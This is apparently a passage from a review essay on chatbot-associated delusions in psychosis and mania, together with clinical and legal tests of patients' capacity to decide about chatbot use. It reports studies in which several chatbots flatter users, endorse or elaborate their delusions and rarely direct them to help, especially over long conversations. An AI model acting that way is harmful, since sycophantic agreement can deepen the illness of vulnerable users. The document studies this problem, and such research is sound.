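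The researchers' definition of potential harm was also broad, since it included cases in which a chatbot was the object of a delusion. A patient who thought that ChatGPT was spying on him could count, even if he had hardly used it and would otherwise have had a similar delusion about something else.

Østergaard accepts that the study does not prove cause, but argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This seems a sound reason for clinicians to ask about chatbot use, because asking takes little effort. The notes do not show how large the risk is, and they include only a handful of cases of mania.

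A second records study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, suggests that people in the early phases of psychosis are especially vulnerable. That would fit the earlier finding that insight is usually worst in a first episode. But first episodes are also when clinicians ask most about changes in a patient's life, so they may simply hear about chatbots more often then.

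### Individual cases, and what to call them

Because records are too brief to show how a delusion developed, researchers have turned to detailed accounts of single cases. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 of these from the press and the medical literature in *Delusions by design*, work that also appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. They found three recurring themes: people believed that they were having a spiritual awakening or had a mission, that the chatbot was conscious or a god, or that it loved them. Many had started by using the chatbot for ordinary practical tasks. The man in case C, who used his chatbot at work before he came to believe it had chosen him for a mission, would fit this pattern.

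These cases show what can happen, but not how often. Journalists look for dramatic stories, and many of the people they wrote about had not been examined by a psychiatrist. Morrin and colleagues conclude that chatbots seem to reinforce delusional beliefs, but that the evidence does not indicate that chatbots cause schizophrenia in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Morrin's group prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis". The preferred term covers delusions whose onset, content or strength is linked in time to sustained chatbot use, without claiming that the chatbot caused them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with "AI psychosis". The people in the reports mostly have delusions, and rarely the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also involve. The term also implies that AI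 caused the illness, which nobody has established. The vocabulary is still unsettled, even within this group, since the same article later uses "AI-associated psychosis" for the clinical phenomenon.

Reports by treating doctors are more reliable than press accounts, and they show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's effect. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a British emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. He had also taken drugs that can cause mania, and Shah and Morrin regard the chatbot as one of several factors, not the primary cause.

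*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who had been awake for 36 hours on call when she began asking GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. The chatbot correctly warned that it could not replace him, but as she pressed it over another sleepless night, it encouraged her belief by producing a long list of his "digital footprints". She became psychotic, recovered with treatment, and relapsed three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Any or all of these could explain the relapse.

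### Tests with single messages

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues used a standard interview for psychosis risk to write 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send. They paired each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), its predecessor GPT-4o, and the free version. Clinicians rated each reply 0 if it was completely appropriate, 1 if somewhat appropriate and 2 if completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

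All three versions did much worse with the psychotic messages. News reports differ on the size of the effect for the free version because the paper contains two estimates. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, reported an odds ratio of 25.84 from the main analysis, which put all three versions into one statistical model. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported 43.37, from a secondary analysis of the free version alone. The two estimates do not conflict, because their plausible ranges, 12 to 54 for the main analysis and 18 to 113 for the secondary one, overlap widely.

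Both figures are odds ratios, so they don't mean that bad replies were 26 or 43 times as common. Odds grow much faster than probabilities when an outcome is frequent. For example, if 5% of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, the odds would be 1 to 19. An odds ratio of 26 would raise them to 26 to 19, or about 58% of replies. That is roughly 12 times as many, which is still bad. An odds ratio of 43 would give about 69%.

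The odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto was about 9 in both analyses, and for GPT-4o it was 14 in the secondary analysis. GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version, but the researchers found no statistically clear difference between GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o. This matters because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The free version did worst, which also matters because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor.

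An exploratory analysis found that grandiose or disorganised messages drew worse replies than messages expressing other unusual beliefs. If this holds up, it is a concern for people with mania. A manic plan for a new company can look much like a sensible one, and a chatbot trained to be encouraging is unlikely to question it.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because ordinary questions are easy to answer appropriately. But one of the researchers, Amandeep Jutla, thinks the study may understate the danger overall, because it used single messages and chatbots tend to perform worse in long conversations. The study also tested only ChatGPT, once per message, and OpenAI has since replaced the versions tested.

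### Tests with long conversations

AI-associated delusions often develop over hundreds or thousands of messages, as Nicholls and colleagues point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). No experiment has followed a real patient for that long, but several have used scripts, simulated users or old transcripts.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 user messages each. The imaginary user begins lonely or curious, becomes deluded and finally plans to act on the delusion. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and disguises them as reasonable requests in the other half. Another model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated.

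The average score was 0.91, but the models varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26 and GPT-5 scored 0.42, while GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.34. The models did worse when the user disguised the delusion, and worst with grandiose and messianic themes. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested getting help. The user's messages were fixed in advance, which is a weakness of the design because the delusion grew whatever the chatbot wrote.

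*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond worse to users who are deluded than to users who are only distressed. It used 30 imaginary users, each in two versions that were equally distressed, but only one of which was also deluded. A language model played each user for 16 turns. The six chatbots recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but they directed deluded users to help less often, by a factor of up to 4.5.

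Two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. The figure was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and between 53% and 61% for three smaller downloadable models. With users who were distressed but not deluded, the figure was below 6% for every model.

Aquilina and colleagues also tried to improve the weaker models with prompts. Telling a chatbot to assess the user's distress before replying did not make it confirm delusions less often. Telling it to assess whether the user was deluded, and to work out how to respond, did help, but deluded users still received fewer suggestions to seek help than other users. The weakest models also did not detect delusions reliably. So prompts reduce the problem of atypical patients without removing it, much as Garcia and colleagues predicted. The scoring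 model saw at most three earlier turns, so it might have missed delusions that built up slowly.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on real conversations. Eighteen people who had suffered psychological harm gave the researchers their chat histories, most of them with GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 extracts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. They then gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the next reply.

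The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 86% of the scored replies. When the researchers ran models on the same extracts, the rate was 16% for GPT-5.4, 50% for a rerun of GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had chosen the extracts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. The fair comparison is therefore between GPT-4o's 50% and GPT-5.4's 16%, which is still a large improvement.

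Chatbots also did worse in longer conversations. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. This is a serious problem for companies that test their chatbots mainly on short conversations. The measure of delusional behaviour can also mislead when taken alone. Qwen3.5-9B, a small downloadable model, endorsed few delusions but discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

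In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in November and December 2025. The messages came from an imaginary user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who slowly became psychotic, with the chatbot itself as part of the delusion. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible illness.

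Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the illness on day 3 and at once told the user to stop talking to it, which the researchers considered premature. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 took five or six days. GPT-5.1 Instant took seven, but did not hold to that view consistently until day 21, and never suggested that the user take a break from it. GPT-4o took 22 days. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not recognise the illness at any point in the 30 days. As the user got worse, these four became more emotionally supportive while continuing to engage with the delusion.

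Claude Sonnet 4 had been the best of the eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine*. A chatbot can apparently challenge a delusion that appears within 12 messages and still miss one that develops over a month. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, so repeating the test might change the ranking. But a good result on a short test is weak evidence of safety for someone like the man in case C.

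The tests show that newer models have improved, but unevenly. OpenAI's models improved most clearly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Anthropic's 4.5 models recognised illness weeks earlier than their predecessors. In *DelusionEval*, however, the later Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as Haiku 4.5 to write as if it had a personal relationship with the user. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise the illness until day 26, though neither Gemini 2.5 model recognised it at all. Companies have since released newer models, and many people still use older or downloadable ones.

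### OpenAI's estimate

Only chatbot companies can see how often such conversations happen. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

The figure comes from OpenAI's own software for classifying conversations, as Diel, Torous and colleagues note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026). Nobody examined the users. The condition is so rare in the data that if the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who, like the woman in case B, never mention how little they are sleeping.

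Even an accurate figure would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because some users would be psychotic or manic anyway. If the 1 in 50 adults who have bipolar disorder at some point spent an average of two weeks a year in mania, about 0.08% of adults would be manic in any given week, slightly more than the 0.07% OpenAI found for psychosis and mania combined. This is a rough calculation, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of adults, but it suggests that OpenAI's figure is not evidence of an epidemic. The estimate is more useful for judging responsibility, because several hundred thousand people may be talking to ChatGPT each week while psychotic or manic, whatever made them ill.

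### Do chatbots cause the illness?

The illness may cause the heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, has more ideas and wants an audience, and late at night a chatbot may be the only audience available. Her chatbot use would rise before her family noticed that she was ill, and they might then blame the chatbot. Lost sleep, drugs or loneliness could also cause both the illness and the heavy use.

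Chance probably explains some reported cases too. ChatGPT has so many users that many of them would develop psychosis each year even without a chatbot. Some of these people will happen to be heavy users, and journalists are more likely to hear about them than about people who talk to a chatbot every night and stay well. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that researchers have no good data on how many people are in the second group.

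Without a comparison group, even a careful clinic could not detect a moderate effect. Suppose it offered chatbots to 100 women like the one in case A. About 12 would become manic within a year anyway. If chatbots raised that to 15, the clinic could not tell which three cases were extra, or whether the rise was due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 patients with chatbots and 2,000 without to detect such a rise reliably.

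The experiments on chatbots avoid these difficulties, since the researchers decide what the user writes. They show that a delusional message can prompt a harmful reply, but they involve no patients, so they cannot show how the reply would affect one. The records and case reports do involve patients but cannot isolate the effect of the reply, so the case for a causal effect depends on combining the two kinds of evidence. It is plausible that weeks of fluent agreement would strengthen a delusion in a person already inclined to it, but much less clear that a chatbot could make a healthy person psychotic.

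Research on how chatbots affect people with psychosis or mania has barely begun. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles on chatbots and mental health harms, of which seven were about psychosis. It would be unethical to give deluded patients a flattering chatbot to see what happened. Researchers could instead follow large groups of patients over time, recording their chatbot use before anyone fell ill, and compare relapse rates before and after a company withdraws an especially sycophantic model.

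### An old illness with new content

Some psychologists doubt that delusions involving chatbots are a new phenomenon. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* similarly observes that delusions reliably incorporate the technology around the patient. On this view, a man who believes a chatbot has given him a mission would once have believed the same of the radio, and he would be just as ill without the chatbot.

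In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that a chatbot may help to construct a delusion. It picks up the user's vocabulary, produces material specific to that user, and agrees without checking anything against reality. Unlike a radio, it can also answer a user who believes he has been chosen and asks why. They present this as a framework that still needs testing.

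The two views are largely compatible, and Carlbring and Andersson themselves regard sycophancy as a danger. Even if the illness is old and only the delusion's subject is new, a chatbot can still make the belief more elaborate or delay a challenge to it. If chatbots supplied only the content of delusions, patients who used them would be no more certain of their beliefs than other patients and would recover just as quickly, which researchers could test.

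The disagreement affects whether psychiatry needs a new diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* sets out the arguments on each side. A recognised diagnosis would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and put pressure on companies. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, and a new label could add to the stigma of psychosis and draw attention away from people who become manic without being psychotic, or who become dependent on a chatbot. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, take a middle course by using "AI psychosis" only for convenience, without making any claim about cause.

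The evidence so far favours caution about creating a new diagnosis. A psychiatrist who saw the man in case C could give him an existing diagnosis, if he met the criteria for one, and record the chatbot as a possible contributing factor, much as she would record cannabis. If she wrote "AI psychosis" instead, her colleagues might not ask about other possible factors, such as lack of sleep.

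## Capacity to decide about using a chatbot

A patient considering a chatbot has to weigh an uncertain danger against an uncertain benefit. Clinicians normally leave that judgement to the patient if she has decision-making capacity. If she lacks it, someone else has to decide for her, although her wishes still count.

### Two tests of capacity

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso proposed the most influential test in 1988. It divides capacity into four abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains in detail:

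- Understanding is the ability to grasp the facts that matter to the decision.
- Appreciation is the ability to see that those facts apply to oneself.
- Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their likely consequences.
- Expressing a choice is the ability to tell other people, by any means, what one has decided.

An illness can damage appreciation while leaving understanding intact. The encyclopedia gives the example of an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She understands what they have told her and can repeat it, but she does not believe it, and she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

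In England and Wales, under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person cannot make a decision for herself if she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option. She may need to retain the information only for a short time. Under section 2, the inability must also result from a temporary or permanent impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. A man who misunderstands a chatbot only because the clinic's leaflet was badly written therefore does not lack capacity.

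Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Assessments Practice Guide* (2026), written mainly for social care staff, stresses that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks she lacks capacity.

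The two tests overlap a good deal. Some researchers equate "use" with appreciation, because people do not use information they don't accept, and equate "weigh" with reasoning. Others disagree, but the disagreement matters little for chatbots, since a patient who thinks a warning is meant for other people will also fail to weigh it. A person who fails either test can lose the final say over her own life, which is why some interpreters of the UN disability convention object to capacity tests altogether.

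### One decision at one time

Doctors once treated capacity as a general trait that a patient had or lacked. They now assess it separately for each decision, because some decisions are harder than others and people should make as many of their own as they can. A patient might be able to choose between two mood diaries but not between two complicated investments. Capacity also varies over time. For example, someone whose medication makes them too drowsy to decide in the morning may be able to decide by the afternoon.

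English judges have had to apply this to the internet. In a 2019 ruling quoted in Mental Health Law Online's *Re A* (2019), Mr Justice Cobb held that deciding whether to use social media for contact with others is separate from deciding about other kinds of contact. He listed what a person must understand to make that decision, starting with the risk that anything shared online may reach strangers. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Capacity to tweet?* (2019), he also thought it unnecessary to assess social use of the internet separately from its use for entertainment or information.

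A court might therefore treat chatbot use as another form of internet use. But a list written for social media is designed for contact with other people, and a chatbot user needs to know that no person is writing the replies. The 2026 practice guide has a section on social media but none on chatbots, so for now clinicians have to work out the relevant information themselves.

Neither a diagnosis nor an unwise choice establishes incapacity on its own. In 2021 a judge found too little evidence that a young man lacked capacity to use the internet and social media, although a psychiatrist who had long been involved in his case thought he lacked it (Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist on capacity*). The rule about unwise choices exists because doctors used to infer incapacity whenever a patient rejected their advice. Most theorists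 now judge capacity by how a patient reaches a decision, whatever that decision is.

Bernard Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver think this goes too far. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it helped her before and nothing else has. Her refusal is consistent with what she currently cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, because most reasonable people would find the choice irrational. Critics reply that this lets the majority's values limit everyone else's choices. This objection is especially strong for chatbots, because people have no settled opinion about them. Many people would disapprove of a woman who preferred her chatbot's company to her sister's, but that preference does not show that she is unable to decide about using it.

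### How often patients lack capacity

*A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) collects the main estimates. In 2015, Lepping and colleagues combined 58 sets of results and found that 45% of patients in psychiatric settings lacked capacity to consent to treatment or admission, compared with 34% in other medical settings, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 2017, Spencer and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of schizophrenia and related disorders and found that 48% of patients had capacity (range 26% to 67%). An earlier review by Okai and colleagues found that a median of 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity.

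The estimates vary this much partly because researchers used different tests and cut-offs and asked about different treatments. Most of the evidence also comes from hospitals, where patients are at their most ill. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* (Vincens Pons, Salvador-Carulla and colleagues, 2020) includes a British study, by Brown and colleagues, of how often staff on psychiatric wards assessed capacity. If staff mainly assess patients whose capacity they doubt, hospital records will make incapacity look more common than it is.

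Outpatients do better than inpatients. Vincens Pons and colleagues report that more than 70% of outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder understood their treatment options, and that capacity generally improved between admission and discharge. The woman in case A, who has been well for a year and a half, is much more like these outpatients than like someone newly admitted. But none of these figures concerns chatbots, and a medication may be easier or harder to understand than a program that talks.

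Psychotic symptoms explain only part of the variation in patients' capacity to decide. In a review by Larkin and colleagues, the correlation between symptoms and understanding was −0.45, so symptoms accounted for about a fifth of the differences between patients. For appreciation, the correlation was −0.23, so symptoms accounted for about a twentieth. Josiassen, Xavier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* that poor cognition, such as trouble with memory or attention, threatens capacity more than the severity of psychosis does.

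Insight is also a strong guide to capacity in psychosis. A review by Ruissen and colleagues found that psychotic patients with poor insight were very likely to lack capacity, while those with adequate insight generally had it. In other disorders, insight and capacity matched less often, and a substantial number of patients with adequate insight still lacked capacity.

Problems with cognition and problems with insight affect a clinic's work differently. Shorter explanations and a second appointment may be enough for a patient who forgets what the chatbot does, but someone who does not believe that she has ever been ill can hear the same explanation repeatedly without concluding that the risk of mania applies to her.

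### Assessing the woman in case A

The clinic has no particular reason to doubt this woman's capacity, so it need not test her formally. But the four abilities suggest useful questions to ask when it offers her the chatbot. NHS England's *Advice on how to undertake the 2-stage test for mental capacity* (2025) recommends open questions that require people to explain the information themselves, since people can answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" without understanding.

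| Ability | A question the clinician could ask | An answer that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Could you tell me in your own words what writes the replies?" | "The night nurse does." |
| Appreciation | "How might using it be different for you than for someone who has never been manic?" | "It wouldn't be. I was never really ill." |
| Reasoning | "What would it give you that a paper diary wouldn't, and what could go wrong?" | "The leaflet has my birthday on it, so I have to say yes." |
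| Expressing a choice | "What have you decided?" | She agrees, refuses and agrees again within a few minutes. |

A worrying answer is a reason to explain again, perhaps with the patient's sister present, before drawing any conclusion. Mental Capacity Law and Policy warns assessors not to treat their questions as a pass-or-fail exam.

The woman asked who could read her conversations and took a weekend to think, which is good evidence of understanding and reasoning. Her appreciation deserves the most attention. In its minimal form, appreciation requires only that she believes mania could return and that the chatbot might affect her differently if it did. Some theorists would also want her to imagine what it would be like to use the chatbot while manic. She has been manic three times, so she is better placed to do this than most people. But psychologists have found that people are generally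 poor at predicting how future experiences will feel, so a clinic that required patients to imagine this accurately would declare most of them incapable.

It is therefore sensible to use the minimal standard. A patient would easily meet it by saying, for example, "When I'm high I think everyone agrees with me, and this thing probably would."

### Two harder patients

Suppose another patient at the clinic says, correctly, that the chatbot is a computer program that predicts words, makes mistakes and is not a therapist. She then says that a spirit chooses the words and that the program is only its voice.

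She understands everything the clinic told her, but she applies it to the program and not to the spirit. The clinician might ask what she would do if the chatbot advised her to stop her medication. She may answer that the program can be wrong but that she would know when the spirit was speaking. The warning about mistakes no longer protects her, so she probably fails the test of appreciation, much like the woman with gangrenous feet.

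The clinician still has to find out where the belief comes from. The encyclopedia distinguishes patients who have lost touch with reality from Christian Scientists, who may reject a doctor's advice because their religion teaches that only prayer heals. If this patient belongs to a tradition in which spirits speak through objects, and treats the chatbot as other members do, her belief may not come from an illness. If it doesn't, she would have capacity under the English test, however strange the clinician found her reasons. Her belief would be more worrying if it had appeared three weeks ago, along with sleeplessness, and had alarmed her own priest.

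The second patient is certain that his neighbours are poisoning his water, but he has no unusual beliefs about machines. He knows that the chatbot is software and that it often agrees with people, and he wants it for company in the evenings. His delusion is relevant to this decision because the chatbot may agree with it. It would not be relevant if the program only reminded him of appointments.

The delusion matters for open-ended conversation because he will almost certainly mention the neighbours. A foreseeable consequence is that the chatbot will agree with him and strengthen his belief. He cannot recognise this as a danger as his doctor does, because he would think the chatbot was right. But if that were enough to show incapacity, nobody with any delusion could decide to use a chatbot, which comes close to judging people by their diagnosis.

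A fairer test is to ask him what he would conclude if the chatbot agreed with him. He might say, "It would probably back me up even if I was wrong, so I wouldn't go by what it said about them." This answer would show that he appreciates how the chatbot works and that this applies to him, even if he remained certain that the neighbours are guilty. If he said instead that the chatbot's agreement would finally prove his case to the police, he would lack the appreciation he needs for this use, though he might still be able to choose the appointment reminders.

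### Agreeing once and judging every reply

The woman in case A agreed to use the chatbot on a single day, but since then she has had to judge hundreds of replies. Each time, she has to decide whether the chatbot is right, whether it has enough information to be right and whether to act on what it has written. Even if she had capacity when she agreed, that does not show that she can make these judgements whenever she uses the chatbot. No clinician could assess her capacity for each one, and most are too small to need it, but her safety depends on them far more than on the original agreement.

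By case B she can no longer make these judgements well. She may still know that the chatbot is software and that the clinic supplied it. But she takes its warm replies as evidence that her company will succeed, and when her sister suggests that she is ill, she answers that she has not felt so well in years. She remembers everything the clinic told her but can no longer apply it to herself, so she cannot treat the chatbot's enthusiasm with suspicion.

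The English rule that a person need only retain information briefly suits a one-off decision, such as whether to have an operation, but it doesn't suit ongoing use of a chatbot well, because the patient still needs to remember the warning when she uses the chatbot months later in the middle of the night. The clinic can conclude from its original assessment that she was able to accept the offer, but not that she can use the chatbot safely now or could validly agree today to keep using it.

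The late nights don't prove that she lacks capacity, since healthy people also stay up planning businesses and resent relatives who object. A psychiatrist would want to know whether she can still seriously consider that she might be manic and weigh the lost sleep against her plans.

### Emotion and values

The woman might have been harder to assess earlier in the same episode. Suppose she had admitted that she was probably becoming manic and that lost sleep had put her in hospital before, but she no longer minded. She would have known the facts, applied them to herself and reasoned from them coherently. Her mood would have changed how much the danger mattered to her, which an assessment of the four abilities does not directly measure.

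Critics have raised the same problem about depression. Many depressed patients do as well as healthy people on interviews based on the four abilities, but they may care so little about their own lives that a serious risk hardly affects their decisions. Jacinta Tan and colleagues found a clearer example when they interviewed ten young women with anorexia. The women scored about as well as healthy people on understanding and reasoning, yet said that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends or life itself.

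Tan and colleagues suggest that anorexia produces such values and that clinicians can therefore discount them. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties with this proposal. First, nobody has fully explained how a value that comes from an illness makes someone worse at deciding. Second, practically everyone with anorexia has these values, so clinicians would in effect be treating the diagnosis as proof of incapacity.

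In a more cautious version, the psychiatrist Scott Kim would ask whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own and, if they seem not to be, whether the change began with the illness. This test works unusually well for mania, because other people can tend to date its onset. The woman protected her sleep and trusted her sister's opinion for eighteen months, then stopped doing both within a fortnight. The test works less well for the man in case C, whose interests shifted over weeks without any recognised illness. People also change their minds about religion for ordinary reasons.

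Users can also act on feelings that contradict their beliefs. Tony Hope and colleagues compare some patients with anorexia to a person who knows that a stick in water is straight but still sees it as bent. These patients know that they are dangerously thin but still feel fat, and they may act on that feeling. Similarly, a lonely user could sincerely tell a clinician that a chatbot is only software and still feel that it cares about him. An assessor who asked only about his beliefs would miss that feeling.

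Adding emotion to the test has its own risks, however. Clinicians have no agreed way to separate emotions that distort a decision from emotions that rightly inform it, and they are likely to distrust the feelings behind choices they dislike. Autistic people, whose emotional responses may differ from the norm, could lose the right to make decisions they are capable of making. It seems safer to treat a sudden change in what a patient cares about as a reason to look more closely than to make normal emotion a condition of capacity.

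### A stricter test for riskier choices

The four abilities come in degrees, but a finding of capacity has to be yes or no, so someone must decide how much ability is enough. Supporters of a "sliding scale" think the required level should rise with the risk. A patient might need only modest abilities to choose between two mild painkillers, but much stronger ones to refuse life-saving treatment.

This reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a patient's choice is a mistake by her own standards, *H* the harm the mistake would do, and *A* the value of letting her decide. Her choice should stand if *pH* is less than *A*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *A*/*H*. If the harm is ten times greater, others should tolerate only a tenth of the chance of a mistake. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but many clinicians seem to reason this way. Fogal and Schwan,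 in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, cite an experiment in which clinicians experienced in assessing capacity were clearly influenced by the risks and benefits of the patient's situation.

Accepting a chatbot will more often be riskier than refusing one, unlike in the usual medical examples, where refusal is the dangerous choice. A patient who refuses a chatbot can generally keep a paper diary and loses little. A clinic that used a sliding scale would therefore need stronger evidence of capacity from patients who agreed than from patients who refused. This takes some deliberate effort, since a patient who agrees gives staff no obvious reason to question her capacity. However, refusing could be the greater risk for someone in a remote area with no other help.

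Culver and Gert object that a person who is competent to decide about a treatment should be free to decide either way. Other critics add that an ability does not shrink because more depends on it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and who is no worse at it when a place at chef school depends on the result. Defenders can accept this and still think it reasonable to demand better odds when failure would do more harm. The standard is also hard to set for chatbots, because nobody knows the size of *H* or how often the harm occurs. A clinic could raise the standard for patients with a history of mania, but would be guessing how far.

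Fogal and Schwan think the sliding scale exposes a fault in the whole concept of capacity. They imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, with the same history of paranoia and mania and the same decision-making abilities. Both refuse, for the same reasons, to let surgeons amputate an infected toe. Another infection would almost certainly kill Hansel but would be treatable in Gretel. On a sliding scale, Gretel has capacity and Hansel does not.

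Fogal and Schwan agree that doctors should overrule Hansel and not Gretel, but they object to the explanation that Hansel "lacks capacity". He is no less able to govern his own life than Gretel, so the doctors are really overruling him for his own good, and the verdict hides this. In the inequality, *p* describes the patient and *H* does not. The verdict also cannot justify taking the decision away from Hansel, because the doctors had to weigh his freedom against his welfare to reach it. A fixed standard would not hide the doctors' reason, but it would give the same answer for both patients.

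Fogal and Schwan would replace capacity with a graded measure of how autonomous a decision is. Clinicians would then weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare, values and fair treatment. Above a threshold most adults could reach, the patient's decision would always stand.

The argument about honesty is convincing, but the replacement for the capacity test does not yet exist, and courts would still need to know who has the final say. Open weighing could also encourage doctors to overrule people more often, since they would no longer have to show that anyone was unable to decide. A clinic offering chatbots can be honest about its reasons and still keep the test. If it thinks a product is too risky for a patient who plainly understands it, it can tell her so and decline to supply it, without pretending that she cannot decide. She is then still entitled to dispute the decision.

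### Could a chatbot assess its user?

The man in case C will not meet a clinician who could assess his capacity, which raises the question of whether the chatbot could do it. In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) suggest that AI could help doctors assess capacity. Doctors often lack training in these assessments, overestimate how much patients understand, and request formal assessments more often for patients from minorities. A program could flag patients who need a fuller assessment, or detect that a patient is confused only because the explanation was poor. But it could also learn doctors' biases from their records, and people might not be able to tell how it reached its answer. MacIntyre and colleagues do not expect AI to replace doctors soon.

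Newer models do fairly well at assessing legal capacity from written case summaries. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on summaries of 234 Turkish court cases, starting in December 2025. The task was to determine whether each person needed a guardian or legal adviser, and on what legal ground. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, matching the recommendation of a board of three medical specialists in 86.3% of cases, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

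For comparison, the boards recommended guardianship for mental disorder in 65.8% of the cases, so a program that always gave this answer would have been 65.8% accurate. Accuracy was only 29.6% on guardianship for old age, disability or serious illness. Turkish law requires the person to request guardianship on that ground, and the summaries did not record whether they had, which partly explains the low accuracy. The task was also easier than assessing a live user in one important respect, because specialists had already examined each person and recorded their findings. Guardianship also concerns a person's affairs in general, whereas using a chatbot is a single decision.

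A chatbot assessing its own user would have only the conversation to go on, and several models have failed to recognise psychosis in a month of messages. It might also influence the result. If trained to be helpful, it could explain the right answer until the user could repeat it, which would test understanding but reveal little about appreciation. The patient who hears a spirit in the chatbot might take the assessment as a message from the spirit, and passing it as proof that the spirit found her worthy. The company would also have a financial reason to let people pass.

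Consent is another obstacle. Mental Capacity Law and Policy tells assessors to let people know that their capacity is being assessed, so a company that secretly scored its users' capacity would fall short of ordinary good practice. Asking users first would give them another decision to make. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, a paper on using language models to help patients consent to treatment, points out that choosing whether to deal with an AI system adds to a patient's mental workload and may weaken their capacity.

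A narrower task is more realistic. If a patient agreed while well, a program could compare how she writes now with how she wrote then and alert her clinic to a marked change. The woman in case B now sends long messages from midnight until morning, which she did not do in the first weeks, when she was recording her mood and sleep. That change would give a clinician good reason to ring her and find out whether she has capacity, though it would not show that she lacks it.

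## Informed consent to a conversational system

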